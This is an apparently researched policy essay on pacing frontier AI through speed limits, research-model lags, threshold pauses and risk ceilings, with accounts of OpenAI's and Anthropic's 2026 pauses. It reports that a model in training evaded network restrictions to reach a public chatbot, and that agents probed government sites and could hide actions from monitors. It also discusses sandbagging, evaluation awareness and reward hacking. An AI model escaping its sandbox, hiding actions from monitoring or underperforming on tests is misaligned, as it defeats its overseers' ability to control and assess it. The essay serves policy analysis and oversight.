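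Publication may also make the research less useful, because companies that must publish all their code may keep their best methods out of safety experiments, and the results would then reveal less about their best models. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of around 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies used it all to improve capability. Companies would publish all results and most code, with exceptions for details such as a model's design, and safety researchers could ask the auditors for more. Regulators would adjust these rules until they seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the share to 25%. The group thinks it might work about as well to let companies keep the research private, while auditors estimate how much it improves their frontier models and adjust the minimum to compensate.

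### A lag on the models used for research

Governments could instead restrict which AI models companies use to build new ones. The AI Futures Project suggests that, to conduct or assist AI research, companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could still train and sell newer models, but it could not use them to develop their successors.

We can use time horizons, METR's measure for comparing models, to estimate how much help this would take away. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Nine months is 9 ÷ 3.6 = 2.5 doublings, and 2 to the power of 2.5 is about 5.7, so the permitted model would have roughly a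 sixth of the frontier's horizon. If the best model could do 24-hour tasks, researchers would have to use one that could do four-hour tasks.

At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, the permitted model would have about two-fifths of the frontier's horizon. A fixed lag therefore holds models further behind the frontier when progress is faster. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because fast progress is riskier and because people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development should expect to lose little under the rule.

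These horizons come from benchmark tasks, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much worse on the messier work inside AI companies. For such work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A seven-month lag would have left researchers in October with agents that succeeded half as often. That would be a real loss, but people would still do much of the research. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

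The lag will slow a company only to the extent that its newest models speed it up, and people disagree about how much they do. METR has found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI's growing role in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) doubts this explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were still too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic may have got the same boost from the same kind of training a year later. In that case, taking away its newest models would slow it less than METR's estimate implies.

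To enforce the lag, auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but staff might then use the newest model for capability work and label it as one of these. A company could also give the old model better tools, which would make it more useful without changing the date its training ended.

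An AI with goals of its own might sabotage its developers' work or train the next model to share those goals. Besides slowing research, the lag would delay when a model capable of this could try it. The public would probably also get each model before the company uses it for research, which would give outsiders time to discover its faults. IT之家 reports that Kaplan has suggested something similar, with companies waiting for a period before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

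### Minimum intervals between releases

Release dates are public, so a limit on how often companies release models would be the easiest to check. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies agree on a minimum wait between frontier releases and lengthen it by perhaps two weeks each time, up to a ceiling of, say, 12 or 24 weeks. Only the first public release of a model above an agreed level of capability or compute would count, so companies could still issue minor updates. They would spend the extra time on outside testing and review.

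Small increases in the minimum time between releases can add up to a long delay. Suppose a company releases a frontier model every six weeks, and an agreement sets a minimum interval that starts at six weeks and rises by two after each release until it reaches 24. The first ten intervals would take 150 weeks instead of 60. No company would have to stop suddenly, and if one broke the agreement, the others could shorten their intervals again.

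However, companies can improve their models without releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, because they do not slow the growth of capability. A company could train new models as quickly as before, use each one for its own research, and release only every third one. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond suspects that most new models will soon be private anyway.

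Release intervals alone would therefore widen the gap between the models companies have and the models the public knows about, whereas a research-model lag would narrow or even reverse it. A government that wanted more time for outside testing could combine release intervals with a lag or a compute limit, so that companies don't get further ahead in private.

### A cap on measured capability

A limit on capability itself would cover every source of progress, including better methods. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Auditors would test companies' internal models as well as their public ones, and the best score could rise by no more than a set number of points a year. The AI Futures Project would instead use such an index to adjust the compute shares, which regulators would tighten if capability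 rose too quickly.

Pachocki prefers a limit based on pretraining loss. Developers have used this measure for years, whereas they quickly outgrow benchmarks. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and at about 0.76 a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more unfamiliar capabilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's proposal combines a speed limit with a series of threshold pauses. Companies would promise not to pass a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they had made a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next limit.

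Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

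| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to IT之家.

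A limit on loss could also change how companies train. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and that they would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. For example, if the rewards are badly designed, a model may learn to get a high score by means its trainers never wanted.

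Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Developers divide text into fragments, called tokens, in different ways, and shorter tokens are usually easier to predict. Microsoft could report that its MAI-2 model scored 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because Microsoft divides text the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggesting that companies measure loss per byte instead of per token. They would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

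OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It cannot be zero, because some text is unpredictable. As models approach the minimum, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so a rule that let loss fall by the same amount each year could permit larger and larger gains in capability.

A benchmark index would avoid some of these problems, since testers can apply it to the finished model. But a company could train its model to score badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors would probably catch this, because they could train the model further on the tested tasks to bring out its real ability, and use AI to search the company's research records for signs of the deception.

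### Limits that adjust

The right speed depends on facts that regulators will learn only gradually, so many proposals let the limit change. Governments could raise a cap on a schedule and delay the next step if tests go badly. The common ceiling in *AI 2040: Plan A* works roughly like this.

A government could also tax the compute that companies use for capability research, at a rate that rises with the amount used. Companies would drop their less promising experiments and pay to continue the best ones. The government could then raise or lower the tax as it learned more. But it could not know in advance how much a given tax would slow frontier AI, and a company that hoped to dominate an enormous market might pay almost anything. So the government could also set a cap that no company could pay to exceed.

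*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by two economists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a theoretical case for a cap that responds to evidence. In their model, a company is scaling up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. People can learn more by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays any benefits.

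The company is more willing to gamble than society is, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or avoids some of the harm. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more. The regulator can use taxes, caps or both, and looks for the rule with the best worst-case result for society across everything the company might know and every appetite for risk it might have.

The solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses the evidence it has to work out how far it would scale up the technology if the decision were its own. It forbids the company to go further, but imposes no tax below that level. The cap rises if the evidence is reassuring and stays where it is if the evidence is bad, in which case the speed limit becomes a halt.

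No rule can guarantee more, because the company may know only what the regulator knows. In that case, the regulator could do no better than make the decision itself, and the cap already allows exactly what the regulator would choose. If the company knows more and decides to stay below the cap, it must have seen a warning or expect to learn something by waiting. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any caution it finds worthwhile is good for society too. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's choice.

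Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon midway, at least if the technology has a finite number of levels. With any other, the regulator could reach a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may adjust its behaviour to influence the new ones.

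Some of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. It assumes that a bad technology does more harm with every advance, whereas many supporters of pacing think today's AI is useful and only later systems may be catastrophic. It also assumes that there is only one company and that the regulator can observe exactly how far the technology has gone. The assumption of irreversibility is more realistic, since nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are public or stolen.

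In an extension, researchers can use the extra time to make a bad technology good. The result still holds if this is no easier when the technology is more advanced. But several people in the 2023 debate believed alignment research goes better with stronger models. If they are right, the extension does not cover the case that matters most for AI.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. They wrote in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and thought the time for any limit might still be some way off.

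### Whether anyone can measure the speed

When the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared, even some sympathetic readers said they had no idea how anyone would measure a speed limit for AI. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives this objection a firmer basis. No measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same increase in capability, the way a degree on a thermometer always represents the same increase in temperature. The ECI is more like an IQ scale, where the distance between scores depends on how the designers built it. A cap of ten ECI points a year might therefore allow a minor improvement one year and a dangerous leap the next.

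Different measures can also disagree about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in three measures but not in a fourth, in which models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Each estimate is uncertain, too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's finding that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A court could not have told from this estimate whether Anthropic had broken a law against advancing more than twice as fast as before.

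One reply is to use several measures, since a company will find it harder to manipulate all of them. Kaplan would combine benchmark scores with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the companies. Loss could be another measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for limits in many pacing plans, and thezvi adds that regulators can learn a lot from the trend in loss within one company before they know how to compare companies.

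The AI Futures Project proposes limiting compute or the age of research models, both of which auditors can check, and measuring capability only to see whether those limits need changing. Regulators would still make mistakes, but they could correct them as long as capability did not jump too far between measurements.

Other supporters reply that the limit they want does not need a precise measurement. thezvi quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter and has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. thezvi also quotes Hammond, who expects that without a slowdown, fully automated research would produce a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. Such a leap now takes three to six months, so progress would be at least 90 times faster, and even a measure that was wrong by a factor of three would detect it.

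This works for a limit far above the present pace, if regulators watch internal models almost continuously, but not for a plan to stretch one year of progress over ten, because an error of a factor of three could turn the decade into little more than three years. Regulators could set a lower limit to be safe, but if their original estimate was right, they would delay useful AI for no reason.

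## Pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold

A threshold pause requires someone to name the dangerous capability and find a way to test for it, but not to choose a safe speed. Developers repeat the test at intervals, with a safety margin so that it turns positive before the model becomes dangerous. If the result is positive and the required safeguards are missing, they stop.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

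Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, develops one such rule. The dangerous capability is the ability to make a lab's software progress three times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2023. Software progress includes better training methods, better prompts and tools, and more efficient ways to run a model. If a lab used to halve the compute it needed for a given result every 12 months, it would do so every four. Three halvings in a year would give an eightfold gain from training methods alone. Davidson compares this to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but considers it much scarier because the lab would start with AI that is already extremely capable.

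Fast software progress would also be hard for outsiders to see. Rivals can estimate how many chips a company has, which lets them rule out a very sudden advance. If a company could advance quickly on the chips it already owns, rivals could no longer rule this out and might rush in case they were falling behind.

A lab that waited until its progress was three times as fast would probably pause too late, since progress might speed up further soon afterwards. Davidson therefore wants labs to pause at either of two earlier warning signs.

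The first is that AI has already doubled the pace. A lab would measure its software progress every two months and check whether it had made three years' worth, at the old pace, in 18 months or less. For the lab in the example, that would mean needing only an eighth as much compute. The long period makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger the pause. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is less of a worry, and one year's progress in six months is enough to trigger it. If nobody knows the cause, the lab should pause at least temporarily while it investigates, using staff surveys and trials that compare people working with and without the AI.

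The second warning sign covers a sudden jump, which measurements of past progress would miss. The lab might give a new model ten AI research tasks and treat success on five without human help as the trigger. The test only has to be easy enough that any model that could plausibly triple the pace of research would pass. It does not have to show how much a model would speed up research. If a model passes but the lab doubts it would make much difference, the lab could pause, let a few employees try the model, and measure how much faster they work. If the lab then decided to go on, it would review the decision every month for six months and prepare a new test that could stop it again.

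To continue past either warning sign, the lab would need security strong enough to keep out a well-resourced state and its own best AI models. It would have to be sure that no misaligned AI was corrupting the training of its successors. An outside organisation would have to approve important decisions, including any to improve capability rapidly. Davidson also suggests a speed limit and, more tentatively, a rule that a lab's AI models spend at least twice as much compute on alignment as on capability. So even a lab that met the conditions might have to slow down.

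Davidson calls the proposal rough, and the safeguards are its least developed part. The note describes what they should achieve but not how a lab would build them. Davidson would let a lab exceed its speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

### How often to test

The right interval between tests depends on how quickly models improve. METR's estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months gives a simple formula:

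growth between tests = 2^(months between tests ÷ 3.6)

If tests are three months apart, a developer whose best model was just below the danger level at one test could have a model with about 1.8 times that time horizon by the next. The table compares this with METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months.

| Time between tests | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
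|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

Testing every three months now allows about as much growth between tests as testing every six months did at the older rate, so a fixed schedule that was once cautious can become too slow.

The safety margin has to be at least as large as the growth between tests. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, developers test every three months, and time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 between tests. Developers would have to stop at about 22 hours (40 ÷ 1.8). If they also needed a month to interpret the results, they would have to stop below 19 hours.

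These figures assume steady growth, and time horizons are only a rough guide to danger. A sudden improvement could take a model past both the warning level and the danger level between two tests. Developers could reduce this risk by testing every new model before anyone uses it, but the model would already be trained by then, which is why Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier. A very wide margin would answer their objection, but it would also stop many harmless models, and the rule would begin to resemble a full halt.

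### The case for waiting until there is a danger

In the 2023 debate, supporters of this design called it a conditional pause and contrasted it with an unconditional one, such as a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. One suggested trigger was a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Developers might have to stop once a model could do 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, and could resume only after showing that the danger would not arise.

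Waiting to pause gives safety researchers stronger models to study, and it might also give them more time. People become more willing to pause as they see clearer evidence of danger, so a pause that begins later could last longer, though the person who made this argument was very uncertain about it. Society would also learn from using the models before the pause, which helps with problems that are hard to foresee, such as misuse.

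There was also a political argument for pausing only at a threshold. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI, but far fewer agreed that anything stronger than GPT-4 was dangerous. A conditional rule also doesn't make companies stop something they already do.

Supporters of a threshold pause admitted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late. But they thought a cautious trigger could make the risk of pausing too late tiny. They also expected the leading companies not to game the rule in the near future, because those companies seemed to care at least somewhat about safety.

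One reply was that governments cannot wait for a positive test before they start to negotiate, because international agreements often take years and the most dangerous models might arrive sooner. This supports agreeing on the trigger early, which is compatible with a conditional pause, and the person who made the argument was willing to accept one. It is harder to know whether the test results would be clear enough to act on.

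### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line

Anthropic had more than two years of experience with such thresholds when it announced a new version of its safety policy in February 2026, and it had found them far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that they posed little risk of helping someone build a weapon. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

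When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, it added the stricter safeguards anyway. A company can do this by itself if it can afford the safeguards. But it will have a harder time persuading competitors or governments to accept a costly pause if it cannot say whether its own model is dangerous.

OpenAI faced a similar problem with its model Astra. In August 2026 it reached the preliminary conclusion that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capability in the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a model has this capability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack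 on such targets from only a general goal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI could have carried on at that point under a rule that required proof of danger, but not under one that required proof of safety. Because of the doubt, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Waiting for a definite answer would have been a mistake in this case, because the company later rated Astra as critical, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December that its own results supported the rating.

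Davidson's threshold is no easier to apply. METR's finding that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, is hard to compare with Davidson's first warning sign, though it sounds similar. METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, whereas Davidson compares labs with the pace of 2020 to 2023. METR also measured overall capability, which depends on compute as well as software. And its estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from well below Davidson's warning level to the danger threshold.

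### Models that hide what they can do

A threshold test also assumes that a model does its best. Davidson's second warning sign relies on the inference that a model that fails the research tasks can't do them. That inference is wrong if the model performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A company might train a model to sandbag to avoid a pause. A model with goals of its own might also sandbag if it could work out that a high score would lead people to restrict it.

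The AI Futures Project proposes further training on the tested tasks as a remedy for companies that cheat. This may also expose a model that is holding back, but testers would need permission to train the model, not just to query it. Davidson's first warning sign is less vulnerable to this kind of concealment because it measures the lab's progress rather than the model's test performance. Even so, a model could help with research at an ordinary pace and hide its greater abilities until later.

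Developers must also decide whether their safeguards are good enough, so they test how a model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. This behaviour is poor evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

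This does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. To find out, testers would have to compare cases in which it suspected one with cases in which it didn't, and only about 4% of the cases could be of the second kind. A threshold pause depends on such evidence, both for detecting a danger and for deciding when it is safe to resume.

A model's behavior in ordinary use or training is harder to explain away than its behavior in tests, so a rule could count serious incidents, as well as test results, as triggers for a pause. That would catch some dangers only after they had begun to cause harm, but incidents prompted much of the action companies took in 2026.

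### What the companies promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model's capabilities passed a threshold, Anthropic would have to introduce the next level's safeguards. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability grew faster than the company's ability to comply.

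Anthropic described the lower levels in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what more capable models would need. It later made some of the thresholds more specific. From March 2025, for example, it had separate thresholds for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher and AI that could dramatically speed up progress, according to its list of changes.

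To meet its policy's level 3 requirements, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what a model answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It began using the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

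Version 3, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. The company gave three main reasons: ambiguous test results had made it hard to convince others of the danger, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. As an example of such a requirement, Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND on protecting a model's weights from the world's most capable state hackers. RAND considered this level of security impossible at present and thought it would probably need government help. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had influenced the decision.

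The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding security measures are now in the second group. The company also promised to publish a list of safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review these reports in some circumstances. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has the same main parts. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop if future safeguards weren't ready, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the company did not weaken any of the safeguards it already had.

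Many critics considered this a broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The employees had presented it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to, unlike vaguer promises about not advancing the frontier. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some observers concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

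That conclusion goes too far, since the policy had already led Anthropic to build safeguards that it kept. But the company's reasons do not fully answer the critics. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that one company alone might be unable to meet the later requirements, and hoped that governments would have joined in by then. If staff knew this, they should not have described the promise as unconditional. The episode suggests that a company may keep an if-then promise while the safeguards are manageable and abandon it before the most demanding ones take effect.

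OpenAI still pledges to pause at the critical level, but it decides itself when a model has reached that level and when its controls are good enough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the case that the model is safe before releasing it. For capabilities that could speed up AI research, this review also applies to large-scale internal use.

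In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would block training or release when a model passes certain thresholds without matching safeguards, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's own policy no longer does this, and a law would also bind its competitors.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI attributed the first pause to its models' break-in at Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra might have reached the critical level. Astra had taken no part in the break-in.

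OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, or a little longer according to The Indian Express, and the company used it to strengthen the systems in which it trains and tests models. It had also stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then reviewed this work case by case before allowing it to resume.

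The restart was only partial, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many Astra experiments also had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. By mid-September OpenAI had released Astra to a limited set of users, and the largest run was still on hold.

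OpenAI also introduced a much smaller kind of threshold pause. Automated monitors now check for signs that a model is stealing data, gaining unauthorised access or evading its safeguards. When they flag a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

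The second pause began after an incident on September 20. OpenAI was training a model to find a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the model tried to reach other search engines, then found a gap in the network restrictions that let it contact a public chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

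OpenAI first stopped that training run, which it does not plan to resume. It then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The company announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites that summer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI promised to resume the paused work only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to need further pauses as AI develops.

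During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the internet, which the company fixed. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the safeguards were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses in its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training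 after security overhaul* (2026).

### Anthropic's two delays

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. No particular incident or test result had prompted the delay.

Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was now moving well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It was also setting up more secure computing systems for its most sensitive model weights. The delay may therefore give safety work more people as well as more time, at least while these people stay in their new jobs.

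Amodei disclosed a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for models this capable, and postponed some launches until it could improve them. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. As Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear, the six-week delay applies to pretraining, and the release pause has no stated length. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly combines the two and describes a six-week delay in releasing a model.

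| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026, about two weeks | Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be critical | Reinforcement learning on the newest models for release | Research that staff had reviewed and approved |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work to test and repair security |
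| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 or later | No specific incident | The start of pretraining for the next model | Smaller research projects |
| Anthropic, no fixed length | Classifiers too weak for the new models | General release of new frontier models | Research and internal use, with limits on one model |

Only the first of these involved a capability threshold that the company had written down in advance, and even that one was partly a response to an incident. Anthropic's release pause follows the logic of an if-then rule, because the company found its safeguards too weak for its models' capabilities. But the pause applied only to the models' public release, not to their development.

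The pauses show that companies will sometimes accept costly delays without a law or a binding promise. Anthropic announced its delays within two weeks of going public, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. However, all four pauses were short or open-ended by the company's choice, and each company decided for itself what would count as enough. We cannot tell from these pauses whether either company would stop for a year if the safeguards took that long to build.

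### A ceiling on assessed risk

Some of these difficulties come from tying a pause to one capability. A regulator could instead set a risk ceiling. Assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes a catastrophe in the next month, and if the estimate was above the ceiling, the company would have to reduce the risk or stop. The ceiling might be a 1% chance per company per month of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's future prospects.

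Assessors could then act on uncertain evidence without settling whether a model had crossed a line. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they think there is a 40% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability, and a 2% chance of catastrophe each month if it does, given the present safeguards. The overall risk is 40% of 2%, or 0.8% a month, which is below the ceiling, so the company may continue. If new tests raise the chance that the model has the capability to 70%, the risk rises to 1.4%, which is above the ceiling, and the company must act. It could pause, or it could add monitoring that cuts the 2% to 1%, reducing the overall risk to 0.7%. A ceiling therefore leaves the company free to choose the cheapest way to become safer.

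A ceiling also covers dangers that nobody thought to test for, and abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Assessors could consider how a company uses its models internally, how well it protects their weights and how its staff respond to incidents.

A company that stayed at the ceiling of 1% risk per month for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. This is slightly above the roughly 10% figure from many experts that Scher and colleagues cite as a reason to halt AI altogether. If three companies did this and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 30%. A monthly ceiling of 0.1% would reduce these figures to about 1% for one company and 3.5% for three. A regulator might also cap the industry's total risk, since under a per-company limit the total allowed rises each time another company reaches the frontier.

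The rule works only if the risk estimates are accurate. Anthropic's risk reports resemble the assessments a regulator would need, but the company writes them itself, and they do not require it to stop at a fixed level of risk. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk that its models will act against their developers' wishes from "very low" to "low", The Indian Express reported. Someone would have to turn such a rating into a number before a regulator could compare it with a ceiling of 1%, and reasonable experts might choose numbers that differ by a factor of ten or more.

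Experience would do little to correct assessors' estimates of catastrophic risk. If the true risk is at a ceiling of 1% a month, a month will pass without a catastrophe 99 times out of 100, and if it is five times the ceiling, that will still happen 95 times out of 100. Assessors could learn more by also predicting smaller events, such as models escaping from test environments, which happen often enough to show whether their estimates are too low. They would still have to judge how often a small escape could turn into a catastrophe.

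## Plans that combine the three designs

Most detailed plans use more than one design, because the best rule depends on how capable AI is and what governments can enforce. A government with few auditors could order a halt immediately, but could not enforce a risk ceiling without assessors it trusts.

### How much time political will can buy

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by the political will behind them. More political will means more time for safety work before AI becomes extremely powerful.

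| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries that cooperate closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that does little else about the risk | Little |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Under Plan A, countries would invest heavily in safety and let capability rise slowly. Under Plan C, the company would have to hand safety work over to AI quickly, and the result might be unreliable. Under Plan D, the team would have only a little compute, which it would use to get research from the company's models and prepare its own handover.

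Greenblatt's personal estimate of the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Greenblatt still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. A small improvement in what companies are likely to do may prevent more harm than a far better plan that governments are unlikely to adopt.

The letters show who provides the time, but not how to use it. Greenblatt helped write a much fuller version of Plan A the following year.

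### AI 2040, stage by stage

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The group recommends the deal and predicts what would follow from it, but does not predict that anyone will make it. The table uses the dates in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the plan.

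| Period | Design | What happens | What starts the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Full halt | Work on new models stops, while people go on using existing ones | Most countries join a body that can supervise development |
| 2030–2035 | Speed limit | Capability rises in managed steps | AI reaches the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | Threshold pause | Capability stays at that level while alignment research continues | Researchers can reliably train honest AI and verify that it is safe |
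| From 2040 | Supervised advance | Countries relax the limits and build superintelligence, with AI models checking their successors | None |

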